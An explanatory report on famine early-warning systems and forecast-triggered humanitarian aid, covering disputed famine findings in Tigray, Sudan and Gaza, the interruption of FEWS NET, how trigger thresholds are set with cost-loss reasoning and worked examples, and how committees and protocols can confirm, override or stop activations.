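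In July the IPC's Famine Review Committee judged that Tigray was at risk of famine by September, depending on the fighting and the supply of aid. Very little aid got through for months afterward. At the end of September the government expelled seven senior UN officials, whom it accused of meddling. After the dispute over the published warning, the IPC produced no further analysis of the region during the war.

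Later evidence contradicted the claim that there was no shortage. In January 2022 WFP reported that nearly 40% of people in Tigray were suffering an extreme lack of food. But WFP used a different measure from the IPC's, and there is no representative survey of deaths during the worst months, so it remains unknown whether Tigray crossed all three famine thresholds.

### Sudan, 2024 and after

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. On 1 August 2024, the Famine Review Committee concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a vast camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher in Darfur. Officials of the army-led government denied it. Two weeks later, the government agreed to reopen the Adré border crossing from Chad, an important route for aid into Darfur. The timing suggests that the finding put pressure on the government despite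 its denial, although diplomats had been asking for months for the crossing to reopen.

Sudan withdrew from the IPC that December, while the committee was preparing a wider finding. In a letter dated 23 December, Sudan's agriculture minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. The next day the committee announced famine in five areas, including Zamzam and parts of the Nuba Mountains, and projected that it would spread to five more.

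The letter also objected that the analysis lacked up-to-date malnutrition data and an assessment of the recent harvest, and it questioned whether anyone could collect reliable data in territory held by the paramilitaries. Those gaps were real, but the two armies were largely responsible for them, and the IPC was not the only source of evidence from Zamzam. In March and April 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had screened more than 46,000 young children there and found 30% acutely malnourished. Its staff measured the children's arms, which is quicker and less precise than a full survey, but a rate that high is hard to attribute to measurement error.

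In November 2025 the committee found famine in El Fasher, which the paramilitaries had just captured after a long siege, and in Kadugli, in the south. In May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people, two in every five Sudanese, were in phase 3 or worse and the risk of famine persisted, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). These findings come from the same system the government rejected, so they are not an independent check on it. But they make it unlikely that the whole country had a good harvest in 2024.

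Forecasts were still useful to those willing to act on them. In 2024, FEWS NET's projections helped USAID, then the American government's aid agency, choose which towns and counties in the Nuba Mountains should receive food by airdrop, a former USAID adviser said in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

### Gaza, 2024 and 2025

In Gaza, some of the objections to famine warnings were sound. In March 2024, five months into the war between Israel and Hamas, the IPC projected famine in the north by May. FEWS NET then concluded that famine had possibly, if not likely, begun there in April. In June, the Famine Review Committee declined to endorse FEWS NET's analysis. FEWS NET had left commercial deliveries and some bakery supplies out of its estimate of available food, and when the committee included them, the April estimate rose from below people's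 needs to above them. The committee also found that the famine projected in March had not occurred, because more food had reached the north, but warned that the risk of famine remained high.

FEWS NET issued another alert on 23 December 2024. It warned that deaths in North Gaza, cut off by Israeli forces since October, would probably pass the famine threshold between January and March. The American ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the alert irresponsible the next day. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people were still in the area, while Lew cited Israeli and UN estimates of at most 15,000. Within days FEWS NET withdrew the alert, and USAID, which funded FEWS NET, confirmed that it had asked for the withdrawal.

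Lew's objection had merit, because the population estimate affects both the famine threshold for deaths and how long any remaining food would last. The threshold is 13 to 15 deaths a day in a population of 65,000 to 75,000, but only two or three in one of 10,000 to 15,000. An error of this size was a good reason to recalculate, but it did not show that the people who remained were safe, since a small population can also starve without supplies.

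The two challenges to FEWS NET's work on Gaza differed mainly in who decided. In June, independent specialists reviewed the evidence and published their reasons. In December, FEWS NET's US government funder asked it to withdraw the alert after a US ambassador had publicly attacked it. The United States was also Israel's main military supplier. The correction may have been justified by the numbers, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on the numbers or on politics. A ceasefire on 19 January 2025 allowed far more food in, so the projection could not be checked against what happened.

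On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. More than half a million people across the Gaza Strip were in phase 5. Israel said there was no famine, raised several specific objections, accused the IPC of relying on information from Hamas, and demanded that it retract the report.

Israel wrongly claimed that the IPC had quietly lowered its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The 30% threshold applies to measurements of children's weight and height. Before the war, the IPC had already adopted a separate 15% threshold for upper-arm measurements. Survey teams in Gaza had only arm measurements, which put acute malnutrition in Gaza City at 16.5% in the second half of July. Israel also objected that the analysts had used only part of the July data, and that the full set gave a rate below 15%. The result was close enough to the threshold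 that the choice of data could affect whether it was met.

The evidence on deaths was weaker still. For a population of nearly a million, the threshold implies almost 200 deaths a day from hunger and disease. Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the entire war. The Famine Review Committee said that most such deaths went unrecorded because the health system had collapsed, and that the ministry's count left out many people whom hunger had made vulnerable to disease. It inferred from the other evidence that mortality had reached the threshold. The IPC's rules allow this, but the famine is then classified with "reasonable evidence", a lower grade than the one for complete data. It is fair to object that the death rate was inferred, but Israel controlled entry to Gaza and could have admitted independent survey teams to measure it.

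After another ceasefire in October 2025, more food came in, and in December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was in famine. Israeli officials treated this as support for their position. But an improvement after more food arrived would also be expected if the August analysis was correct, as with the famine warnings for Somalia in 2022, so the December report doesn't show what the death rate was in August.

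### The forecaster goes offline

FEWS NET stopped work a month after it withdrew its Gaza alert. The new Trump administration had frozen foreign aid, and on 27 January 2025 USAID ordered the contractor that managed FEWS NET to stop work. The website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. The US Geological Survey, which supplied some of the network's satellite data, launched a limited site that its programme manager described as "in no way a replacement".

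FEWS NET was one of many programmes that stopped when the US government froze almost all of its aid, and there is no sign that a particular forecast provoked the shutdown. The saving was small. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the contract had cost about $64 million in the previous year. Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, compared this with the $15 billion a year that the United States spent on humanitarian assistance. The contract cost about 0.4% of that amount.

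Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that FEWS NET relaunched its website in late June 2025 and that its management would pass to the State Department. FEWS NET (2025) called the interruption "a brief pause", but it lasted five months and included the usual date of the February outlook, so any comparison of the network's forecasts across 2025 will be incomplete. The network also said that its teams would have to fill gaps in the data they had failed to collect during the interruption.

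FEWS NET's interruption in 2026 affected only some countries. In January the United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia, accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying a warehouse that WFP used. In June, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) warned of famine in southern Somalia if flooding was extreme. FEWS NET published no updates on Somalia after July. Its regular brief on food needs, published on 14 August, omitted Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries it had usually covered and to which the United States had cut aid.

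Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now heads the charity Refugees International, told NPR that if the government let the reports continue, "they're basically documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. The choice of countries fits Konyndyk's explanation, but no document or official has confirmed it. On 31 August, after several organisations protested, the department said reporting on all three would resume in September. FEWS NET had also published nothing on the hunger crisis in Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

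Somalia still had some analysis from the IPC, which published a report in September 2026 and in November updated its projection for displaced people around Baidoa, where the risk of famine was receding. The IPC and FEWS NET have different political weaknesses, so losing either one removes a check on the other. The IPC depends on the cooperation of the government whose country it is assessing, and Ethiopia and Sudan withheld theirs. FEWS NET can reach a conclusion without the government's consent, but depends on a single donor for its existence.

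### Whether a trigger removes politics

After the Somali famine, Seal and Bailey suggested funds that would pay out on pre-agreed warnings "without recourse to political decision-making". Some of the people Lentz and Maxwell interviewed similarly hoped that machine-learning models combined with triggers could take politics and indecision out of the response.

Somalia in 2011 is the strongest case for forecast-triggered aid. If a fund had agreed a year earlier to pay when FEWS NET and the FSNAU issued a famine warning, it would have released money in March, four months before famine was declared. No official would have had to risk a career on an uncertain forecast, because the donors would have accepted the chance of a false alarm when they set up the fund. Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and Islamic charities still had access, with some restrictions, to areas under al-Shabaab control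 and could have started work earlier.

Seal and Bailey argue that a timely response requires not only money but also agencies that are present in the area, have access to the people at risk, have the staff and supplies to help them, and are safe from prosecution. A trigger would not have brought WFP back to southern Somalia or led al-Shabaab to lift its ban. It also would not have changed American law, which applied to the agencies' conduct regardless of when their money arrived.

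Donors also decide how much to give. In *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money. But it comes with uncertainty*, Lieberman (2021) quotes a WFP adviser who said CERF's staff "did a lot of work" to persuade its donors to accept uncertain forecasts before the fund set aside up to $140 million for anticipatory action in 2020. This moved the political argument to an earlier, calmer time, which is a real gain, but did not end it. The sums were also small beside the need. According to Lentz and Maxwell, only about $40 million went to anticipatory action as drought returned to Somalia in 2021. This was 4% of that year's $1 billion humanitarian plan, and the rest still depended on donors' decisions.

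A government can also interfere with a trigger by controlling the data it relies on. If a scheme released money when the IPC classified a famine, officials could block the payment by refusing to allow a survey. The payment would also give them a new reason to care about the result, whether they wanted the aid or feared the publicity. Rainfall and river levels are much harder to suppress because satellites and foreign weather centres can observe them, and Lentz and Maxwell note that information about natural hazards attracts less political pressure. But war and the obstruction of aid were the main causes of hunger in Tigray, Sudan and Gaza, so a rainfall trigger could have worked as designed in all three without ever releasing money.

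Finally, a trigger depends on someone producing the forecast. A scheme tied to FEWS NET would have received no new projections for five months of 2025, and one for Somalia would have lost its updates in the summer of 2026, just after a warning of famine. Unless its rules covered missing forecasts, either scheme would have acted as if no crisis had been forecast. A designer can reduce this danger by naming a second source in advance and by having people examine the situation when a forecast is missing.

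## Setting the trigger

The designers of a trigger decide in advance what donors and officials would otherwise argue about during a crisis. They choose the event and how severe it must be, the forecast to use, the lead time, the probability at which to act, and the action to take. These choices constrain one another. For example, an agency that needs three weeks to buy and deliver seed cannot use a forecast that is accurate only three days ahead.

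### How severe the event must be

Designers usually describe severity by a return period, the average time between events at least that severe. A flood with a five-year return period has a 20% chance of occurring in any year, but such floods do not come at regular intervals. If each year is independent of the last, about one decade in nine has no such flood, and about one in three has at least three.

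A long return period reserves the money for the worst shocks. Shortening it helps people more often but costs more. The Viet Nam Red Cross combines the two approaches, drawing on the Red Cross's central fund for a one-in-five-year heatwave and using the same trigger at lower intensities for other activities.

Next, designers estimate how much harm a hazard of each size does. According to PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, they combine expert knowledge with statistical models, then map where a forecast hazard would hit vulnerable people. This work can change what forecasters measure. Viet Nam's meteorological institute used to forecast only temperature, which is a weak guide to the harm heat does. After working with the Red Cross, it began to issue a heat index that includes humidity.

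A return period calculated from old records can mislead if the hazard is changing. Flooding in South Sudan's Sudd wetlands has been so extensive since 2020 that a threshold based on a fixed return period would have fired every year. The South Sudan Red Cross instead looks for an extreme rise from the season's lowest flood extent, according to *Future Fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026). Its review of 40 anticipatory plans found that only 3%, or about one plan, adapted the trigger to a changing hazard.

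### Which forecast, and how early

Three schemes show how much triggers can differ. Anticipation Hub's *Developing triggers for forecast-based financing* details the winter and heatwave triggers, and OCHA's *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026) details the cholera trigger.

| Scheme | Information used | Lead time | Condition for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia, dzud (drought followed by severe winter cold) | A government risk map that combines 11 measures, such as snow depth and pasture | One month | The highest risk level covers at least 20% of the area in three or more provinces |
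| Viet Nam, urban heatwave | Forecasts of temperature and the heat index | Preparation at six days, action at three | At least two days above 37°C, with the heat index above its 99th percentile |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, cholera | Weekly counts of suspected cases and deaths | None, since the outbreak has begun | At least one indicator at the top alert level for three weeks running, and one confirmed case |

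The designers of Mongolia's scheme saved money by using a map that the government already issued every November. Other agencies trusted the map, and in the winter of 2019–20 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization used the same trigger to start its own assistance. The Congolese scheme releases money only when an outbreak is almost certainly unusual, which leaves less lead time. It can release $750,000 up to four times in two years, so one local outbreak does not use up all the money.

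Designers need forecasts for past years to find out how often a trigger would have been right. Weather centres can produce these by running today's model from the conditions recorded on past dates. National services often issue forecasts without such a record, according to *Verification of forecasts for extreme rainfall, tropical cyclones, flood and storm surge* (MacLeod, Easton-Calabria and colleagues, 2021). Global forecasts are easier to test and often free, and individual forecasters can't adjust them. However, global forecasts can miss local weather, especially on small islands and in mountains. Kenya's flood scheme uses both kinds. The Global Flood Awareness System triggers action seven days ahead, and the national meteorologists' three-day forecast can stop it.

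Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, identify three trade-offs in designing these schemes: confidence against lead time, accuracy against simplicity, and adaptability against consistency. Confidence and lead time conflict because forecasts usually improve as the event approaches, while the agency has fewer useful actions left. If a forecast becomes good enough three days before a storm and a distribution takes five, the agency cannot finish in time. It can address this by working faster, accepting a less certain forecast, or waiting for forecasting methods to improve.

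Agencies mostly had no such opportunity with tropical cyclones until they shortened their procedures. Haiti's two-stage trigger can start readiness work 120 hours before landfall. Agencies receive the money for the main work at the same time, but may spend it only if the forecast meets a second threshold at 72 hours. Otherwise they must return it. If a cyclone causes massive need even though its forecast didn't meet that threshold, agencies can still receive money for an early response based on observations of the storm.

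### The probability at which to act

A designer can derive the probability threshold from two amounts of money: the cost of acting, C, and the loss that acting avoids if the event happens, L. Let p be the forecast probability of the event.

- An agency that acts pays C whether or not the event comes.
- An agency that does not act loses L if the event comes and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L.

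Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the cost-loss rule, which is to act when p is greater than C/L.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the event exceeds 10%, even though just above that level the event will not happen roughly nine times in ten.

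The rule assumes that the forecast is reliable, meaning that p matches the real frequency of the event. It also gives a dollar that a flooded family loses the same weight as a dollar that a donor spends. But a family that loses its only cow may never recover, which is a reason to set L above the cow's market price and so to act at a lower probability.

False alarms can add costs beyond that of the action itself. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), which proposed matching forecast thresholds to humanitarian actions in this way, includes the expense of returning supplies to a warehouse and the damage to an agency's reputation. If each false alarm costs an extra F, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(L + F). For an action that costs $1 million and avoids $4 million in losses, an F of $500,000 raises the threshold from 25% to 33%.

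F can also be negative. OCHA looks for activities that would still benefit people after a false alarm, such as repairing a water supply. If half the money were equally useful without the event, the threshold in the same example would fall to 14%.

Officials can require much more accuracy than the cost-loss rule does, as a British pilot of extreme-rainfall alerts shows. Flooding followed nine of 36 advisories in the areas studied. An action that prevented losses worth four times its cost would have just broken even on those advisories. But emergency responders said they could do little beyond raising awareness if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct. Under the cost-loss rule, a 70% standard makes sense only if acting prevents losses worth less than one and a half times its cost, or if false alarms do great harm. The responders may have been thinking of their reputations, or of disruptive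 actions such as evacuation.

### A worked example

Suppose acting costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of losses if the event occurs. Ten events occur in 50 seasons. The trigger fires before seven of them and fires four times when no event follows, so its false alarm ratio is 4/11, or 36%.

| Policy | Times acted | Cost of acting | Avoidable losses suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
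| Always act | 50 | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Follow the trigger | 11 | $11 million | $12 million | $23 million |
| Perfect foresight | 10 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

Never acting is the cheaper of the two policies that need no forecast. This is consistent with the cost-loss rule, since without a forecast the chance of an event is 20% every season, below the 25% threshold. Following the trigger saves $17 million compared with never acting, which is 57% of the $30 million that perfect foresight would save.

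Each hit saves $3 million after the cost of acting, and each false alarm wastes $1 million, so the scheme would break even with three false alarms per hit, or 21 false alarms in all. Few donors would expect a scheme to break even when 75% of its alarms were false.

An agency might raise the probability threshold because it is embarrassed by four false alarms, or lower it because it is worried about three misses.

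| Trigger | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0% | $28 million |
| Original | 7 | 3 | 4 | 36% | $23 million |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 12 | 57% | $25 million |

Every activation of the strict trigger is a hit, yet it is the most expensive of the three triggers. The loose trigger adds ten activations to the original's 11, but only two of the ten are hits. This 20% hit rate is below the 25% needed to justify the extra activations. The best threshold is the one at which the least certain activations are only just worth their cost, and a designer who tries to minimise false alarms will set it too high.

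Real forecasts show the same pattern. MacLeod and colleagues examined cyclone-track forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Acting only where the probability of a strike was at least 90% would have caught 20% of strikes, with a false alarm ratio of 16%. Lowering the threshold to 80% would have caught 30%, with a false alarm ratio of 20%. The lower threshold is clearly better for an action with the costs in the example.

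### If early action helps less than assumed

The $4 million is the least certain number in the example, because nobody observes the losses that would have occurred without the aid. Stephens and colleagues report that conservative studies put the avoided losses and other benefits at $1.30 to $3 for every dollar spent, though some estimates reach $7 or more. If the conservative figures are the benefit per dollar when the event occurs, the probability threshold should be between 33% and 77%.

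If the forecast still gives seven hits, three misses and four false alarms, but acting avoids only $2 million per hit, never acting costs $20 million and following the trigger costs $17 million. The saving falls from $17 million to $3 million, and the scheme breaks even at only one false alarm per hit. If acting avoids less than about $1.57 million per hit, the scheme does worse than never acting. At $1.3 million it loses $1.9 million over the 50 seasons, even though the forecast is just as accurate. Judging a trigger therefore requires estimating the losses that acting avoids as well as testing the forecast.

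A scheme that saves money on average may also need many years before it is very likely to have done so. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, simulated a million possible histories of a one-in-five-year event, with an action that cost $200 and prevented a $1,000 loss. One forecast predicted 80% of events, and 40% of its alarms were false. It took about 20 seasons to reach a 95% chance that acting on this forecast had cost less than never acting. It took at least 50 years with a forecast that predicted 40% of events and had 60% false alarms, which is similar to a seasonal forecast for Kenya's March–May rains.

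Schemes based on seasonal forecasts get only one trial a year, so donors may cancel a good scheme after a few unlucky seasons or expand a poor one after a few lucky ones. Luck can also affect the choice of threshold. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that a threshold chosen for its past performance may do worse on new forecasts if the sample was small or conditions have changed.

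Humanitarian organisations have rarely applied the cost-loss method in full, according to MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, partly because they lack good figures for forecast skill, costs and losses. Some designers start from the budget instead. When planning its first pilots, the Red Cross set aside €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo, which limited how many worthwhile actions it could pay for. One cyclone plan in the Anticipation Hub's *Trigger database* has a five-year return period and no stated probability. Working from a budget keeps the fund solvent but does not show that each activation is worth its cost.

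The scheme in the worked example spends an average of $220,000 a season, but it needs the full $1 million available whenever the trigger fires. It needs more than that to cover two activations in a row.

### Matching the action to the forecast

Each action has its own threshold because each has its own cost and benefit. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues first rule out actions that an agency could not finish in time, then those that are too expensive given the forecast probability. A forecast of a few days leaves no time to dig a drainage canal, but a seasonal forecast gives volunteers time to clear existing drains. A low probability may justify a flood drill, which is useful practice anyway, but not an evacuation.

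One forecast can therefore trigger several actions, each at a different probability. An agency might prepare supplies where the chance of a cyclone strike is 80% and evacuate people only where it is 90%. Thompson and Gibbins recommend such graded triggers for established schemes, along with rules for cancelling an action if the forecast weakens. They think new schemes should usually stay simple.

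Repeated activations complicate the calculation. If sandbags protect a village for three months, a second forecast in that period should not pay for more sandbags. If several false alarms have made people ignore warnings, the next activation may achieve less. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for lost trust and for losses that build on one another, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about such compounding.

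### Simplicity and flexibility

A more accurate trigger is often harder to understand. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins that a fixation on accuracy leaves very few people able to explain the system, so "if you have a hiccup, the forecast and the trigger get blamed". Another, who worked on insurance for governments, found that countries did not understand payouts based on modelled losses, and that this was a bigger obstacle than the extra basis risk of a cruder method.

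A simple trigger can fail when the hazard is complicated. A drought can begin with late rains, too little rain overall, or a dry spell after a good start. A trigger based on total seasonal rainfall alone could miss a dry spell that killed the crop. A survey respondent said that combining indicators for several of these patterns had let a scheme respond to different kinds of drought.

Thompson and Gibbins also consider relying on a model for more of the decision. A computer could compare all the likely paths of a hurricane and recommend where to position aid, using information that a single threshold discards. They warn that this takes power from human decision-makers, and that the model may lack information about the local situation and be unable to take responsibility for the decision. They recommend that designers work with the people affected, with or without such a model.

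The remaining trade-off is between consistency and adaptability. A fixed trigger treats the same forecast the same way every time, so its funders can estimate in advance how often they will pay. Insurers require a fixed trigger because a contract needs an objective, measurable condition. Start Ready's fixed triggers allow it to buy insurance against a year in which activations use up its money. Unlike a committee, however, a fixed trigger cannot take account of a war or an epidemic that its designers did not foresee.

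Even a measurable condition can be disputed. Mexico had a catastrophe bond, a form of insurance financed by investors, that paid according to a hurricane's central pressure. It paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced sum after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, one storm chaser's unofficial readings significantly influenced the pressure estimate. If the payout rose gradually with the storm's severity, any single reading would matter less.

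### Two kinds of basis risk

Basis risk can arise even when the forecasting model is sound. If a reliable forecast gives a 75% chance of a flood, there will be no flood one time in four. Thompson and Gibbins call this Type I basis risk. Type II is the risk that the probabilities are wrong, for example if floods follow only 40% of the forecasts that gave a 75% chance.

A risk pool, which covers many schemes from one fund, can average out Type I. The pool owes money when a trigger fires, whatever the weather does afterwards, so its managers mainly need to know how often its triggers will fire. Across many separate places and years, the actual frequency should be close to the one they calculated. Managers can also budget for false alarms: if 100 independent activations each rest on a reliable 75% forecast, about 25 will be in vain. The averaging works less well if one cause, such as El Niño,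 sets off many triggers in the same year.

Suppose the forecast gave a village a 20% chance of flooding, the trigger correctly did not fire, and the river flooded anyway. The forecast may have been perfectly reliable, but a successful activation in another country does not replace the village's animals or bring back people who drowned. Thompson and Gibbins argue that this is why insurers and other funders tend to value accuracy, confidence and consistency, while communities and first responders care more about lead time, simplicity and adaptability. Governments and aid agencies often manage both the money and the response, so they have to compromise between these priorities.

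Pooling does not remove Type II. If every scheme in a pool uses the same faulty model, their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Insurers protect themselves by writing short contracts and updating the model before they renew. A community learns that the model is faulty only when the money does not come. This happened in Malawi's 2016 drought, when African Risk Capacity's model used unsuitable data about crop planting.

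Errors in forecast probabilities can be large. MacLeod, Easton-Calabria and their co-authors compared 20 years of ECMWF rainfall forecasts with estimates of the rain that fell. For extreme rain in Myanmar, the forecast probabilities were about five times too high, so when the model gave a 100% chance, extreme rain followed about 20% of the time. In the Philippines, the probabilities were at least three times too high.

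In the worked example, acting was worthwhile when the chance of the event was above 25%. A designer who took the Myanmar probabilities at face value would act at a stated 25%, when the real chance was roughly 5%, and would get about 19 false alarms for every hit. Even at a stated 100%, the real chance was too low to justify acting. The researchers caution that their test may have been too harsh, partly because it required the rain to fall in the right small square of the map and the rainfall estimates contain errors.

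Forecasters can correct known errors of this kind by adjusting the probabilities to match past frequencies, but the adjusted forecast will then rarely give a high probability of extreme rain. The same centre's cyclone-track forecasts needed much less correction. When they gave a 90–100% chance of a strike, one followed about 85% of the time. A forecaster's good reputation for one hazard is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts of another are reliable.

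### Whether anyone has tested the forecast

Thompson and Gibbins report that the forecasts used in anticipatory schemes are not routinely tested on the variable that triggers action. Scientists usually test a weather model on its average performance for standard variables such as rainfall. A trigger may depend on something more specific, such as whether one river will pass its five-year flood level a week from now. Agencies often lack the staff to test how well forecasts predict such events, so they choose available forecasts from respected providers.

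The evidence for this finding is thin. Thompson and Gibbins collected 28 survey responses and interviewed six practitioners. Half of the survey respondents worked on scheme design, and only one was a donor and one a beneficiary. The researchers say that neither sample is necessarily representative, and they draw no conclusions about how common any practice is. Their evidence for the lack of testing comes from three interviewees and one survey respondent, which is enough to show that some schemes have the problem but not how many.

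The work on Myanmar and the Philippines is an independent reason to take it seriously. MacLeod and colleagues knew of no evaluation of the relevant national forecasts. They also tried to assess a storm-surge system that others had suggested for the region, but couldn't because no past forecasts were available.

In a test against river measurements in Myanmar, the version of the Global Flood Awareness System then in use could keep its false alarm ratio below 40% at some stations for floods with a two-year return period. It caught fewer than 20% of five-year floods, the severity that Red Cross plans commonly use, and more than half of its alarms for them were false at every probability threshold. A designer who checked only the two-year floods would have greatly overestimated how well a five-year trigger would work.

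## Who decides when the threshold is near or crossed

Some schemes act on forecasts that nobody has tested for that purpose, so it matters whether anyone can overrule the forecast on the day. An override is a decision to act when the trigger has not fired, or to hold back when it has. It requires human review, meaning that a person examines an individual decision before it takes effect and has the power to change it. Some schemes allow almost no human review once the forecast crosses the threshold, while others have no threshold at all.

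| Arrangement | Example | What people still decide once the forecast arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Release on the trigger | CERF's plan for floods in Bangladesh, 2020 | Almost nothing about the money |
| Confirmation by a committee | Bangladesh Red Crescent, Cyclone Amphan, 2020 | Whether the forecast has met the threshold |
| Action in steps | Red Cross societies in Madagascar and Mozambique, Cyclone Gezani, 2026 | Whether to continue as the forecast changes |
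| No fixed trigger | Start Fund, and CERF's ordinary emergency grants | Whether to pay, how much and for what |

### Release on the trigger

CERF's frameworks come closest to automatic payment. The UN's senior official in a country asks for a framework, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, endorses it for an initial two years. When a forecast reaches the trigger, CERF pays for pre-approved projects through what it calls an "automated allocation process".

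In Bangladesh in 2020, the Emergency Relief Coordinator approved a flood plan on 26 June, eight days before the forecast reached its first threshold. Gettliffe's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* describes the release as "almost automatic" because the agencies had completed every approval by then. It also reports that CERF approved the money within four hours, its fastest allocation up to that time. A second threshold, reached on 11 July, started the distribution, and the agencies helped about 220,000 people within five days.

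CERF was faster still in March 2025, when Cyclone Jude approached Mozambique. Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, announced that it had released $6 million in 13 minutes, according to Anticipation Hub's *OCHA and UN CERF support anticipatory action ahead of Tropical Cyclone Jude* (2025). But people still took part in the decision. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique* reports that the forecast reached the threshold for action at 6 p.m. on 7 March, and that the head of the national disaster agency, INGD, confirmed the activation the next day through a government technical council. Fletcher also made his announcement on 8 March, so the 13 minutes probably ran from the formal activation, some hours after the forecast first crossed the threshold. Jude made landfall on 10 March.

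OCHA's *Mozambique* (2025) sets out the plan behind that payment, which allows an override in one narrow case. The plan's main trigger is a forecast of winds of at least 119 km/h in any of six named districts, or at least 89 km/h in any of four others. If no forecast meets these thresholds in time, an observed landfall with winds of at least 119 km/h, or more than 120 mm of observed rain in three days, can still release money for early relief. When only the rainfall condition is met, the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator in the country or CERF's secretariat can stop the activation within 48 hours of landfall if they judge that the harm is too small to justify the money. The override applies to the condition that is probably the weakest indicator of damage, since heavy rain does much more harm in some places than in others.

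Another rule in the same plan removes discretion. If the forecast reaches the threshold less than six hours before landfall, nobody carries out the early actions, however severe the storm looks. The government set this limit to protect aid workers and the people they would be helping. It also spares local teams from weighing their own safety against a community's needs.

### Confirmation by a committee

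Bangladesh's weather service issued its first warnings of Cyclone Amphan on 15 May 2020, and the Bangladesh Red Crescent put its district staff on standby. Its activation committee met on 18 May, examined the forecast and other data, and agreed that the danger threshold had been reached. The cyclone made landfall two days later. *The effectiveness of anticipatory humanitarian action for cyclone response in Bangladesh* (Shahjahan, 2025) reports that by then the Red Crescent had distributed supplies to 36,500 people in 192 shelters.

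A committee of this kind can catch a faulty data feed or an outdated forecast. It also takes time, and the Red Crescent had very little. Earlier simulations had shown that sending money from the capital would take too long, so the Red Crescent made funds available in the districts.

A later evaluation found that people in the supported shelters were more likely to have received water and sanitation supplies, had fewer problems there and reported better health just after the storm. It found no clear effect on how much property they saved, but saving property was not the aim of the aid. Shahjahan works for the Red Crescent, but these results concern the effects of the aid, not the committee's decision. That decision matched the threshold, so an automatic rule would have released the same money, perhaps a few hours earlier.

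In Mozambique, the government confirms activations for several organisations at once. On 27 December 2025, the Mozambique Red Cross acted on a declaration by the government's disaster agency, INGD, that floods threatened the Licungo river basin, rather than on the threshold in its own protocol. This was the first Red Cross protocol activated that way, after the international federation changed its procedures to allow it, according to Anticipation Hub's *Partners in Mozambique act in anticipation of floods*. The federation released about $225,000, and the Mozambique Red Cross helped around 10,000 people in the five days before the flood peaked.

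A single government declaration lets every agency start together and gives communities one consistent message, but it also lets the government delay or refuse. Mozambique's government has used this power to start aid, while Ethiopia and Sudan rejected famine findings that embarrassed them. Someone designing an aid program in a country like those two would have reason to keep a trigger that works without official consent.

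### Stopping partway

Forecasts keep changing after a trigger fires, and some protocols let staff stop the aid. Two of these protocols were used in February 2026, when Cyclone Gezani threatened Madagascar and then Mozambique.

Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* (2026) describes the Malagasy Red Cross's thresholds. Preparation begins when at least one of three forecasting centres gives more than a 50% chance that a tropical storm or cyclone will make landfall within seven days. Full action begins when the national weather service forecasts landfall within 48 to 72 hours, with winds above 118 km/h. Staff check the forecast again 24 to 48 hours before landfall. If the storm has changed course significantly, they can halt distributions and return the goods to the warehouse, but only if they have not yet mobilised the communities, because withdrawing the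 aid after that could cause social tension. A decision can therefore become irreversible while the forecast is still uncertain. Stopping the response to Gezani would have been a mistake, because the cyclone struck Madagascar on 11 February and killed at least 31 people by the provisional count.

The Mozambique Red Cross had good reason to stop its early aid partway through. INGD, the national disaster agency, declared an activation on 9 February, when forecasters expected winds of 120–140 km/h, just above the national threshold of 119 km/h. The Red Cross had planned to help 10,000 people in Inhassoro district. It issued warnings and handed out materials for strengthening houses and schools, but left the distribution of buckets, soap and other hygiene supplies unfinished when later forecasts showed weaker winds in the district, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society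 implements anticipatory actions*.

Gezani never made landfall in Mozambique. It still killed four people and affected about 9,000 in six other districts of the same province, according to WFP's post-storm report, *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique*. Stopping was right for Inhassoro, but it could not move the aid to the districts that were hit. Stopping wasted little because the society had begun with actions that were cheap or useful in any weather. If it had handed out all the aid on the first day, the later forecasts would have come too late to save any of it.

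### Deciding without a fixed trigger

Start Network's Start Fund has no fixed trigger. A member agency raises an alert about a crisis, and a committee decides whether to pay. CERF's ordinary emergency grants are also discretionary. The UN's senior official in the country requests money, CERF's secretariat reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator decides. In especially urgent cases, the Coordinator can allocate money without a request.

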